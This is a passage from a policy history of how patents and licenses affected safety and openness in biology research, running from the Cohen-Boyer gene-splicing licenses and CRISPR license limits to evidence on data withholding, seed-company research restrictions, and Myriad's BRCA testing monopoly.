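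NIH then asked other federal agencies for their views. Fredrickson later sent their written comments to a Senate subcommittee. The National Science Foundation saw no reason to treat these inventions differently and called any move toward government ownership "a step in the wrong direction." The Department of Agriculture thought a safety condition would be unnecessary because Congress was about to extend the rules to everyone. Jordan Baruch, who had succeeded Ancker-Johnson at the Commerce Department, supported requiring universities to comply with guidelines when they licensed the inventions.

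The Justice Department opposed leaving ownership to the universities. Joseph Hill, head of its civil patent section, endorsed a Senate draft modeled on the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. Under the draft, the government would own recombinant DNA inventions made with its money unless it waived the right, and nobody could patent an invention useful solely in recombinant DNA research. Hill conceded that perhaps no one knew whether the field deserved the same treatment as atomic energy, but he thought ownership would give the government greater control.

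The National Institutes of Health answered mainly that the department had relied on a draft bill whose sponsors had since dropped its patent provisions. That was a weak reply, because Hill's proposal addressed who would police the licensees. A federal agency, unlike a university, could have inspected them, but NIH soon made it clear that it did not want the job.

Fredrickson gave Stanford his decision on March 2, 1978. Universities could keep and license recombinant DNA inventions as before, but NIH would amend their agreements to allow licenses only to companies that gave assurance of meeting the Guidelines' containment standards. These standards covered physical barriers and weakened host organisms, but not the Guidelines' other requirements, such as advance notice. NIH also dropped the idea of reviewing licenses itself. The analysis describes the arrangement as an inadequate substitute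 for legislation, justified only until a law passed. Congress passed no law, so the arrangement remained the main federal condition on companies that did not receive federal money.

### What the Cohen-Boyer licenses required

Reimers first drafted a clause requiring companies to follow the Guidelines and send evidence of this to NIH or its parent department. He recalled that NIH did not want to be an enforcement agency, so Stanford softened the wording. He remembered the final version as saying that companies would "make efforts to follow the safety guidelines, or something like that." If that is right, the clause asked for less than the assurance that Fredrickson had told Stanford to obtain.

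There is no sign that Stanford or NIH ever checked a licensee's containment, or that Stanford withdrew a license over a safety breach. Neither was likely to hear of a breach, because NIH had declined the reports and Stanford had a small licensing office.

The safety clause also arrived late. The Patent Office issued the first Cohen-Boyer patent on December 2, 1980, six years after Stanford applied. Companies used the technique without a license until Stanford announced its terms in the summer of 1981. NIH had already loosened the Guidelines twice, so by the time companies signed, most routine work needed little containment. A patent owner can do little to impose safety conditions until the patent issues, and by then the period when researchers know least about the hazards may be over.

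Stanford kept the price of a license low. Reimers set the royalty at 0.5% of sales for a finished product, such as a protein drug. He set it at 10% for sales of the altered cells themselves, because a company could otherwise buy the cells cheaply and owe nothing on the valuable protein they made. Later licensees paid higher rates. According to a 2007 history of the program by Maryann Feldman, Alessandra Colaianni and Connie Kang Liu, a company also paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year.

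Kramer reported in *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents* (1981) that Genentech, Eli Lilly, DuPont and other large companies had commented on several drafts of the agreement, and that Stanford offered favorable terms to those that signed by December 15, 1981. The companies that would have to obey the safety clause therefore had a chance to comment on it.

Reimers had strong reasons to avoid a legal challenge to the patent. He considered it "a bit flaky" and was unsure whether its claims would cover the proteins that engineered cells made. Stanford had also lost the right to patent the method abroad by filing after publication. If a large company had sued and won, there would have been no royalties and no safety clause. He refused Genentech's request for an exclusive license covering all polypeptides, the class of molecules that includes insulin, because he wanted every company to use the method.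 The National Academies noted that an exclusive license might have led the major drug companies to put resources into attacking the patent.

This policy gave the license the reach that a safety rule needs, since nearly every company in the field would sign. But companies signed partly because the license cost little and imposed few obligations. Inspections and penalties would have made a lawsuit more attractive. Stanford might still have been able to ask for more, since many companies were already following the Guidelines voluntarily and might not have objected to a firm promise to do so.

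Published counts of the licensees differ because they refer to different times. Kramer's figure of 200 was Stanford's estimate of the companies then involved in genetic engineering and its forecast of how many would eventually sign. Feldman and her coauthors counted 73 licensees by the December deadline and 468 over the life of the patents. The 468 figure is the best measure of the program's reach. *OTL overview*, a presentation from Stanford's licensing office, puts the program's income at $255 million, which other accounts round to "over $250 million."

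Stanford kept 15% for managing the patents and split the rest with the University of California. Cohen had given up his personal share during the controversy, but according to Reimers he decided to take it after all, probably in 1983 or 1984. By then the public argument had largely died down.

Since the universities earned more as companies used the method more, they had a financial reason not to suspend a licensee. That incentive was probably weak, because losing one of several hundred licensees would hardly have reduced their total income. Stanford also feared bad publicity, which gave it a reason to enforce the conditions. The lack of anyone to check compliance explains the lack of enforcement better than greed does.

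While the courts were undecided about patents on living things, Stanford dropped its claims to engineered organisms and pursued only the method. Reimers worried that a company could use the method in another country and sell the product in the United States without infringing. He obtained a legal opinion that the US International Trade Commission could block such imports, but product claims offered better protection. Stanford revived them after the *Chakrabarty* ruling allowed patents on engineered organisms, and the Patent Office granted them in 1984 and 1988.

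The ruling therefore strengthened the license and any safety promise in it. Burger had predicted that patents would affect only the pace of research, but they could also have affected precautions in this way. The clause was too weak, however, for the ruling to have made much practical difference. The Bayh-Dole Act replaced the institutional patent agreements for new federal grants without adding a rule that licensees must meet containment standards. Under the Act, a university that patented a new gene technique in the 1980s could ask its licensees to be careful but did not have to.

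### CRISPR and gene drives

Another university-linked patent owner used licenses more forcefully in 2016. The Broad Institute, a research center affiliated with MIT and Harvard, owns important patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR. That September, it gave the seed company Monsanto a nonexclusive license to use CRISPR in agriculture, but not to make gene drives, produce sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new ones each season, or develop tobacco for smokers. The Broad also refuses to license CRISPR for editing human embryos, eggs or sperm for reproduction.

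In the Cohen-Boyer clause, Stanford asked companies to take care while doing permitted work, whereas the Broad ruled out certain products entirely. A private patent owner can enforce a product ban more easily than a requirement to take care. A seed company cannot sell sterile seeds in secret, and a competitor or farmers' group would probably report the sales, but a leak from a fermentation tank may never become known outside the factory. Only the limit on gene drives is mainly about physical safety. The Broad's other terms reflect disputed views about farming, smoking and human reproduction.

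A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the organism. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The biologist Kevin Esvelt helped develop the idea of building gene drives with CRISPR, and Harvard applied for a patent. Esvelt has proposed using such patents to require researchers to publish their plans before they begin experiments, so that other scientists and the people who live nearby can object.

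This proposal would reverse the usual effect of patents on openness. The Commerce Department had exempted companies from giving notice because notice threatened their patent rights, whereas Esvelt would make notice a condition of using the patent. The proposal suits gene drives because one careless release could affect people in several countries, and few companies have yet invested enough in the technology to resist. But Harvard, which owns the patent, could license it on other terms, and researchers could use a type of gene drive that the patent doesn't cover.

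Christi Guerrini and colleagues called such restrictions "ethical licenses" in a 2017 article in *Nature Biotechnology*. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies the politics of patents, argued in *Nature* in 2018 that governments should use the patent system to regulate gene editing instead of leaving the choices to scientists and their institutions. Her objection is serious because the Broad's officials chose the limits on Monsanto themselves, and farmers or patients who disagree cannot vote on the limits or appeal them. But the Broad could act without waiting for a legislature.

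License limits apply only to people who need a license. The Broad lets academic and nonprofit researchers use CRISPR without one, so its ban on gene drives does not restrain the university laboratories where most gene drive research takes place. The University of California also claims to have invented the basic method and licenses its own patents. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist working in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos, a use that the Broad refuses to license. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practicing medicine illegally, under criminal law that applied whether or not he had signed a patent license.

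Even strict license conditions last only as long as the patent. The Cohen-Boyer patents expired in December 1997, and after that a new company could splice genes without promising Stanford anything. This mattered little for gene splicing, because scientists had become much less worried about it. A gene drive, however, could go on spreading after its patent expired, and by then nobody would need the owner's permission to build another. Inventions that no one can patent never carry such conditions. Atomic weapons, for example, cannot be patented, so the government has to control them by other means.

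## Delay and withheld data in university biology

Esvelt would use patents to make researchers publish their plans earlier. Critics of university patenting have mostly worried that biologists who hope for a patent will instead publish later and keep data and materials from their colleagues. If biologists do this, Burger was wrong to predict that patents would affect only the pace of research. Since the 1990s researchers have surveyed thousands of biologists about these practices, and economists have compared what happens to patented and unpatented discoveries. Nearly all of their evidence is about openness rather than hazards.

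### Why a patent can hold up a paper

US law lets inventors file for a patent within a year of publishing, but in most other countries they can't patent a discovery they have already published or presented at a conference. The National Academies' *Influence of Technology Transfer on University Research Norms and Practices* points out that the extra year is of little use for the most valuable discoveries, because a drug company that licenses a discovery usually wants to sell the product abroad.

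Patent law does not require a long delay in publication. A university only has to file before the paper appears, and journals take months to publish most papers. Since 1995 the Patent Office has also accepted provisional applications, which are cheap and informal and preserve an inventor's filing date for a year. In 2004, 75% of applications from universities and other nonprofits were provisional, compared with 30% of all applications the Patent Office received.

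Filing in a hurry is also risky, because a later claim gets the benefit of the early date only if the provisional application described the invention in enough detail. The University of California lost its broad claims to insulin genes because its 1977 application gave only the rat sequence. A patent lawyer may therefore have good reason to ask for more experiments before filing, which delays the paper.

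Companies that sponsor university research also ask for delays. In a survey that Jerry and Marie Thursby published in 2007, half of the sponsoring companies tried to put a delay clause into 90% of their contracts. The average delay was four months, and some companies wanted a year. By about 2010 the National Academies thought concern over these delays had receded, partly because universities had settled on standard terms that allowed only short ones.

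### What biologists reported

In 1997 David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of 2,167 life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most NIH money. About 20% had held back results for more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Nearly half of them gave a patent application as a reason, and nearly a third wanted to protect their scientific lead. Scientists who were commercializing their research had about three times the odds of other respondents of having delayed a paper. About 9% of respondents had refused to share results with other university scientists.

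Six months is much longer than it takes to file a patent application, so many of these delays probably came from related steps, such as gathering data for a broad claim or negotiating a license. The link with commercialization is also hard to interpret, because the results a scientist can sell are often the ones rivals want most, and the scientist might have guarded them just as closely without the prospect of a patent.

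Eric Campbell, who worked with Blumenthal, led a second survey in 2000. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at 100 universities replied. Of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. Each scientist made many requests, and colleagues refused only about 10% of them. Geneticists who had refused requests most often cited the effort of producing the material (80%), the need to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish (64%), and the need to protect their own (53%). *Codifying Collegiality*, a later article on data-sharing policy, cites a broader measure from the same survey, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists reported withholding data.

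*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* reports on a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences. About 23% had asked for information or materials behind published research and not received them, and about 8% said they had refused such a request themselves.

These surveys all date from long after 1980, so they cannot show whether biologists became more secretive when the law changed. The sociologists John Walsh and Wei Hong compared surveys from 1966 and 1998 and concluded, in a 2003 letter to *Nature*, that secrecy had increased in step with competition. But federal funding and the biotechnology industry also grew during those 32 years, among other changes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law.

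### The anticommons argument

In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg gave a different reason to worry about patents. A commons, such as a shared pasture, tends to be overused because nobody can keep others out. Heller and Eisenberg warned that biomedical research could become an "anticommons," in which many owners can each keep others out, so a resource goes unused if any one of them refuses permission or asks too much for it. Heller had first used the idea to explain why shops in Moscow stood empty in the early 1990s while kiosks crowded the sidewalks outside.

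A company might need licenses to several separately owned gene fragments to make one product. The owner of a research tool might also demand "reach-through" rights, a claim on whatever the user later discovers with it, and such claims could accumulate. Owners and users could in theory negotiate a solution, but Heller and Eisenberg doubted that they would, because every negotiation takes time and money, universities and companies want different things, and owners tend to overvalue what they have.

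Their article also described a danger to patients that later studies have mostly not examined. A company developing a drug wants to try it on a whole family of related receptors, the molecules in the body on which drugs act, to learn about side effects early. If different owners hold patents on those receptors and the company can't get all the licenses, it may start testing the drug in animals and people knowing less about side effects than it could have.

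### Patents ignored and materials refused

Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed 70 people connected with biomedical research to look for an anticommons, and published the results as a chapter of the National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003). They found that researchers could usually get the knowledge they needed. Some took licenses, and others went ahead without them, often unaware of the patents. But only ten of the 70 were academic researchers, so Walsh and Cohen followed up with a survey.

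*Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) gives the full results that its authors had summarized in 2005. In a random sample of 414 biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, nonprofit institutes and government laboratories, only 5% regularly checked for patents that might cover their work. Of the 381 who answered whether they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the past two years, 32 believed they had. Four of the 32 changed their approach because of difficulty getting access, five finished an experiment more than a month late, and none gave up a line of research. Patent owners almost never charged them a fee.

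This happened even though academic scientists had no legal protection. In 2002 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Madey v. Duke* that a university cannot rely on a general research exemption. Only 2% of the researchers started checking for patents after the ruling. Universities had sent more warnings to their staff, but those who received one were hardly more likely to check (5.9%) than those who did not (4.5%). Most academic biologists still behaved as if research use was free, as NIH had mistakenly believed in 1977.

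Walsh and colleagues also asked each scientist about the last major project they had seriously considered but did not start. The table gives the share of respondents who rated each reason for not starting it as more than moderately important.

| Reason for not starting the project | Share |
|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 62% |
| Too busy | 60% |
| Not feasible | 46% |
| Not scientifically important | 40% |
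| Not interesting | 35% |
| Too many groups doing similar work | 29% |
| Unreasonable terms for things the project needed | 10% |
| Too many patents on things the project needed | 3% |

A random sample could miss trouble in a few important fields, so they also surveyed 93 academic scientists who worked on three proteins that carry signals inside the body. Drug companies were very interested in all three, and the Patent Office had granted more than 60 patents related to one, more than 90 to another and more than 760 to the third. With so many patents and kinds of owners, an anticommons should have appeared in these fields if there was one. About 3% of the scientists had stopped a project in the previous two years because of a patent. The sample is small, but it comes closer to testing Heller and Eisenberg's argument than most later work, which usually concerns a single owner.

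Scientists had far more trouble getting materials such as cell lines, proteins and engineered animals. About three-quarters of the random sample had requested materials from another laboratory in the previous two years, and 18% of their requests to other academics went unfilled. Each year about one scientist in 14 abandoned a project for this reason. Among genetics researchers, the rate of refusal seems to have risen from 10% in Campbell's survey to 18%. Campbell had asked only about published work, but when Walsh and colleagues telephoned many of the people who had been refused, they found that requests for unpublished materials did not explain the difference. Suppliers reported leaving only 6% of academics' requests unfilled, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 18%.

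A patent on the material did not significantly affect whether a request was filled. Requests for drugs were much harder to fill. Scientists refused more often if they had more competitors, published more, or received more requests relative to their budgets. Those who had engaged in business activity also refused more often, but Walsh and colleagues estimated the increase at only about 1%.

"The problem is not patents per se," Walsh said in The Scientist's *Tying up science*, pointing to competition and commercial interests more broadly. The distinction is sound, but the legal changes of 1980 may still have contributed. The Bayh-Dole Act encouraged universities to commercialize their discoveries, and commercial habits might make scientists less willing to share even unpatented materials. Universities also began to require formal agreements before researchers could send out materials. According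 to the National Academies, agricultural biologists at four universities complained that these agreements put "sand in the wheels" of their exchanges.

### Citations and engineered mice

Scientists may not behave as they say they do. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, looked instead at citations to 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the Patent Office later granted a patent on the same discovery, on average about three years after publication. Scientists could therefore read and cite the work before anyone had the right to stop them from using it. If patents hinder later research, citations to these articles should drop after the grant, relative to citations to similar articles that never led to a patent.

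Citations dropped by 9% to 17%, and the decline grew over time. The version published in 2007 put it at roughly 10% to 20%. Murray and Stern called this a modest anticommons effect and were cautious about its cause. The decline was steepest for articles by public-sector scientists, which is odd, since these scientists told Walsh that they ignored patents. Once a patent is granted, its owner may start to demand licenses or stricter terms for materials, and scientists may respond to those demands without ever reading the patent. Murray and Stern also found no significant effect for patents on research tools, where Heller and Eisenberg had expected the most trouble.

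Kenneth Huang and Murray found a similar pattern with 4,270 patents on human genes. Scientists published somewhat less about a gene after its patent was granted, and the decline was larger if the patent was broad, a private company owned it, or the gene had commercial potential.

Better evidence of cause comes from engineered mice, including the cancer-prone mouse that Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart made at Harvard. The university patented the mouse and licensed the patent exclusively to DuPont, which had paid for some of Leder's research. DuPont wanted reach-through rights and the right to review papers by scientists who used the mice. It also controlled Cre-lox, a technique for altering genes in mice. In 1998 and 1999, NIH reached agreements with DuPont covering both the cancer-prone mice and mice made with Cre-lox. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property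 protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had needed costly licenses and had to report to DuPont every year. After the agreements, they could fill out a one-page form and pay a small fee.

The agreements did not cover mice made by the more common "knock-out" method. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to measure the effect of easier access. They linked 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them and tracked later citations to those articles. After the agreements, scientists who had not worked with the cancer-prone and Cre-lox mice before, many of them at new institutions, began to cite the articles on those mice and took the research in new directions. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that citations rose by 20% to 40%. Scientists did not create fewer new mice of these types after the agreements,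 though they might have if the old terms had been an important reward for creating them.

The patents stayed in force throughout, so the restriction came from DuPont's terms. But DuPont probably could not have imposed those terms so widely without patents, because laboratories could have bred the mice and shared them. This is the clearest case of expanded patent eligibility itself reducing openness, and a government agency undid most of the damage by negotiating with DuPont.

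### Celera's contracts and gene patents

Governments and charities funded the Human Genome Project. Under rules that researchers had agreed in Bermuda in 1996, its laboratories had to post their data openly within 24 hours, partly to discourage patents on genes. Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, also started to sequence the genome in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but users had to agree not to redistribute it, and companies that wanted to make products with it had to negotiate a license. Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year, although they knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003.

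Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, counted 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera held in this way for up to two years. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on links between each of these genes and diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

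Part of that gap arose because the public project sequenced genes of known medical importance first, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. To account for this, Williams also checked what happened to a gene after it became public, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes would come first, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Research on a gene increased when its data became free, but scientists still knew less about the genes that had waited the extra year. She estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The world would not necessarily have been better off without Celera, because its competition may have sped up the public project.

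Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, asked the same question about gene patents and got a different answer. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before the grant, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes in applications that the Patent Office granted with genes in those it refused. They also used the fact that some examiners grant more patents than others, so the outcome depends partly on luck. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or products.

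The two results are compatible because Celera protected its data by contract, which worked more like a trade secret than a patent. A company had to sign Celera's terms to get the sequence, so nobody could use it without knowing them. A gene patent application, by contrast, has to disclose the sequence, and after publication anyone can read it, including the academic scientists who go on to ignore the patent. Celera was also applying for patents on many of its genes, and its customers couldn't know that most of the applications would fail. The 20% to 30% figure may therefore partly reflect fear of patents.

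Sampat and Williams's method also cannot measure how much the hope of a patent delayed the first announcement of a gene. Every gene they compared was in a patent application, and an inventor who kept quiet before filing would have done so whether or not the Patent Office later granted the patent. Their result is still good evidence that granted gene patents rarely blocked later work.

### What patents disclose

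Patents also make public information that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu measured this in a 2023 article, *Patent Publication and Innovation*, using a law that made the Patent Office publish most applications 18 months after filing. The law covered applications filed from late November 2000 on and made American inventions public about two years earlier than before. They compared the American patents with European patents on the same inventions, whose publication dates the law did not change.

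Later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies were wasting less effort on the same inventions. Companies in fields where the Patent Office had been slowest also increased their research spending. This is strong evidence that people learn from patents, because a change in the law, rather than the inventors' own choices, determined the timing.

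Patent disclosure probably adds more to public knowledge when the applicant is a company than when it is a university. A professor has usually published the discovery in a journal well before the patent application becomes public, as the three-year gap in Murray and Stern's sample shows. The benefit should be largest for research that companies would otherwise not have published.

Patent law can also help researchers get materials. If a written description is not enough to let others make a new organism, the applicant has to deposit a sample in a recognized collection, and the public can order it after the patent is granted. The deposit does not give anyone permission to use the organism commercially, but it keeps the owner from blocking access by ignoring requests, as academic laboratories often did.

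### Hazards and the checking of results

None of these researchers studied whether biologists who seek patents hide accidents, neglect containment or keep quiet about harm. Blumenthal and colleagues came closest, finding that more than a quarter of the scientists who had delayed a paper, or roughly one in twenty of all respondents, said they did so partly to slow the spread of undesired results. Those results might include toxic effects, but also treatments that did nothing or findings that annoyed a sponsor.

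In Campbell's survey, 28% of the geneticists said they had been unable to confirm published research because colleagues had refused them data. This is a failure of the safety norm that outsiders should be able to check a claim, although most findings in genetics pose no danger if they turn out to be wrong.

Restrictions on publication are more worrying when the material is a drug. In a survey by Walsh and colleagues, 30% of written agreements limited what the recipient could publish, but 70% of those for drugs did. Companies asked for such limits much more often than universities did. A limit might only let the supplier read a paper a month early, and these figures do not show whether suppliers used the limits to hold back unfavorable results. Companies can impose similar limits on scientists who want to test a finished product.

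The National Academies thought patents were clearly interfering with research in only one field, genetic tests for patients. Mildred Cho and colleagues surveyed 122 directors of clinical laboratories, and 30 said their laboratory had stopped offering at least one test because of a patent or license. If only one company performs a test, patients can't get a second opinion from another laboratory, and other scientists have fewer chances to check its results.

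A scientist who discovers a hazard before filing for a patent could face a conflict between warning others and protecting the right to a patent. In 1977, NIH passed on a suggestion to address this problem by waiving foreign patent rules in emergencies. A limited rule of this kind took effect in China in 2021, giving inventors who first disclose an invention in the public interest during a national emergency six months to apply for a Chinese patent. The conflict is probably rare, because a scientist can often describe a danger without giving away the invention, as Chakrabarty did when he warned about his own bacterium.

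## Control over who may test a patented product

Once a product is on sale, independent researchers may find hazards that its maker missed or kept quiet about, if they can get the product and test it. A patent owner can stop them, because a patent covers use of the invention and testing is a form of use. The owner can also sell the product under a contract that forbids research. Sellers can impose such terms without a patent, as some software licenses do, but when a product is patented, a buyer who dislikes the terms can't get the same thing from a rival. Seed companies and a cancer-testing company had this kind of control, and scientists objected that outsiders could not check their products properly.

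### The research exemption

The National Institutes of Health believed in 1977, with some basis, that anyone could use a patented invention for research. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments," or to see whether it worked as described. The second purpose would cover much independent testing.

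Later courts read the exemption narrowly. In 1984 the Federal Circuit ruled that a generic drug company had infringed a patent by testing a sleeping drug for its FDA application. Congress responded that year with a separate exemption for work reasonably related to submitting information to drug regulators. This second exemption does not cover pesticides, so it did not protect scientists who studied insect-resistant crops for the EPA.

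The Federal Circuit settled the matter for universities in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, had run a laser laboratory at Duke for almost a decade. After he left, Duke kept using equipment covered by his patents, and he sued. The trial judge accepted Duke's argument that it was only doing research, but the Federal Circuit rejected it. Judge Arthur Gajarsa wrote that the exemption protects only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry." The court reasoned that research is a university's business, since it educates students and attracts grants, so the exemption did not cover it even if nobody hoped to make money. The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003. Cai's law review article, also titled *Madey v. Duke University*, concluded that the ruling had practically eliminated the defense for academic research.

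Most academic biologists carried on as before, and patent owners rarely gain much by suing a university laboratory. But an owner has more reason to object when the research might show that its product works badly. State universities also have some protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that states are generally immune from patent suits for damages. Many people who test crops work for state universities, so a seed company that wanted to control their research could not rely on its patents alone.

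### Seed patents and the tag on the bag

The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 let breeders stop others from selling a new plant variety, but it allowed other people to use the variety for research and farmers to save its seed. Ordinary patents, which the Patent Office opened to plants in 1985, include neither exception. The expansion of patent eligibility therefore let seed companies choose a form of protection that gave others no right to do research on their varieties.

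The 1985 change also had benefits. Moscona (2026), in *Flowers of Invention*, compared crops that gained a lot from the change with crops that gained little. Some crops, such as corn, already had natural protection because companies sell them as hybrids, which only someone with both parent lines can reproduce. Moscona found that patents led companies to invest more and develop more new varieties in crops without this protection, and that yields rose. Farmers paid more for seed, but land values and profits rose in the counties most exposed to the change.

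Corn seed companies therefore had less need than soybean companies for patents to stop farmers from replanting. They needed patents more to stop rivals from breeding engineered genes into their own corn. The most important of these genes came from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and made the plant produce a toxin that kills insects. By 2008 more than half of US corn contained a Bt gene.

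The EPA regulates these toxins as pesticides. Because insects can become resistant to them, it required farmers to plant some ordinary corn as a refuge, where susceptible insects survive and breed with any resistant ones. According to CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, the EPA also required the companies to have farmers sign agreements to follow these rules. So a safety regulation was one reason corn buyers had to sign a contract.

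The companies' agreements went further than the refuge rules. Under the terms on the tag of every bag of engineered seed, buyers agreed not to use the seed for research. Normally, a patent owner's control over an item ends when the owner sells it, so a scientist could have bought a bag and planted it without infringing. At the time, however, the Federal Circuit allowed owners to attach limits to a sale and enforce them by suing for infringement as well as breach of contract. The Supreme Court ended this in 2017, when it held that a sale uses up the patent rights in the item whatever the contract says, though the seller can still sue the buyer for breach of contract. Growing new seed from purchased seed still requires permission, because the Court ruled in 2013 that this amounts to making copies.

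### What the corn scientists told the EPA

In February 2009, public-sector corn insect specialists submitted two comments to EPA advisory panels, one of them from 24 specialists in 17 states. They wrote that because of the purchase agreements, "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions," and that the EPA's advisers were getting too little data from public scientists. They withheld their names because nearly all of them needed the companies' cooperation to do their work.

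Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues gave a fuller account under their own names in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (2010). Before engineered seed, a public scientist could buy any seed, pesticide or tractor on the market and test it. With engineered seed, the scientist's university had to negotiate permission for each study, which was slow and expensive, and the company could influence the design or restrict publication. Scientists were reluctant to propose such experiments in grant applications because they couldn't promise to finish them.

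In their experience, the studies most likely to run into trouble were those that measured toxin levels in different parts of the plant, looked for effects on other insects and on streams, or compared several companies' products. A comparison needed every company's consent, and any company could pull out if its product was doing badly. In The New York Times' *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research*, published the month of the complaint, Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota said he had to stop a study comparing three companies' corn against rootworms when Syngenta withdrew its permission.

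The agreements that gave scientists permission to study the insects could also keep them from advising the government. The EPA excluded scientists with ties to industry from its advisory panels, and a signed research agreement with a seed company could count as a tie. Some of the people who knew most about the insects were therefore ineligible.

The scientists' case is convincing even though they did not count the studies that companies had blocked or claim that anyone had hidden a known hazard, and they thought that research done under the agreements was sound. A favorable result is hard to trust when the company chooses its testers and can stop their work.

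### The companies' reply and the research agreements

The companies said that they supported university research but needed the restrictions to protect their intellectual property and comply with regulations. William Niebur, who led crop research at DuPont, argued that companies had to police how people grew these crops because the government regulated them. An EPA spokesman answered that the agency required only the management of insect resistance and that the companies had added the other restrictions themselves. The companies had better grounds to worry that campaigners who wanted to discredit the crops might publish poor studies, which Sappington and colleagues accepted was a real problem.

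In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association brought seed companies and public scientists together in Ames, Iowa, and in September its leaders approved a set of principles. Public scientists would be able to compare yields and pest control, study insect resistance and effects on the environment, and test the crops as animal feed. The principles did not address breeding with the seed, analyzing the patented genes or developing ways to detect them. Each company would sign an agreement covering all the scientists at a university for several years, so that the scientists would not have to ask permission for each study.

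The companies refused to take the research ban off the tag, and antitrust law prevented the association from forcing its members to adopt the principles. The companies soon disagreed about what the principles meant. Two major companies said informally that scientists could breed colonies of resistant insects, which are essential for studying resistance, while two others interpreted the principles as not allowing it.

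### How the agreements have worked since

The early evidence is mixed. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010) reported that Monsanto had made concessions but that researchers still found companies reluctant to allow independent studies. In 2011, however, Aaron Gassmann and colleagues at Iowa State University published evidence that rootworms in some Iowa fields had become resistant to the toxin in Monsanto's corn. The following year, according to the campaign site GMWatch, a group of scientists told the EPA that the toxin no longer protected yields well enough. They also criticized Monsanto's advice to add insecticide, saying it hid how far the resistance had spread.

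By then, at least some public scientists could produce results that a company did not want and take them to the regulator. Monsanto had been selling the corn since 2003. Scientists might have noticed the problem earlier if they had been free to compare products from the start. But resistance also takes years to develop, and there is no way to tell how much the restrictions delayed its discovery.

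Nobody seems to have surveyed crop scientists about the agreements more recently. hashmag.gr's *Όλοι πληρώνουν το τίμημα*, a Greek version of an article from June 2026, says no outside study has evaluated how vulnerable patented crops are to new pests and diseases, so even the US government does not know. That would fit with the 2009 principles, which left out the analysis of patented genes. The article also says the Justice Department argued in a May 2026 court filing that seed patents hold back competition and research.

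The samples that patent applicants deposit in public collections are another way to get seed. Inari, a gene-editing company, got Corteva's seed from such deposits, and Corteva sued in 2023. Martin (2026) reported in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* that Inari agreed to destroy the material and everything it had developed from it. Inari was a commercial rival, so the case does not show how a court would treat a scientist who only wanted to test the seed, but it would still make a cautious university lawyer hesitate to approve such testing.

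Contracts can also outlast patents. In July 2026, Law360's *Bayer Defends Fees For Seed Tech With Expired Patents* reported that Bayer was asking a judge to dismiss a suit over corn technology fees it charged even after the last patents had expired. A contractual ban on research could also continue after the patents expire, though it would matter less once rivals could sell the same seed without the ban.

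A bill now before Congress, the Fair Seeds for Farmers Act, would limit protection for engineered seed and outlaw some contract terms. In *In Defense of Golden Geese*, written for a technology policy institute, Giddings (2026) argues that the bill would destroy the incentive to develop better crops. Moscona's findings support the view that patents encouraged new varieties. They support the research ban much less strongly, because a company could let public scientists test seed that is already on sale and still stop its rivals from copying it.

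### One laboratory for BRCA tests

Some inherited mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase the risk of cancer. By the estimates available in 2010, a woman with such a mutation had a 35–85% lifetime risk of breast cancer and a 16–60% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer. Some women who test positive have their breasts or ovaries removed, so a false positive or false negative can do serious harm.

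Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, controlled the US patents on both BRCA genes. NIH had paid for part of the research, and the University of Utah managed patents from that research under the Bayh-Dole Act and licensed them exclusively to Myriad. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) describes how Myriad cleared the US market of commercial competitors by 1998 through warning letters and two lawsuits that ended in settlements. Myriad remained almost the only American laboratory openly offering full BRCA tests to patients until the Supreme Court ruled against its patents in 2013.

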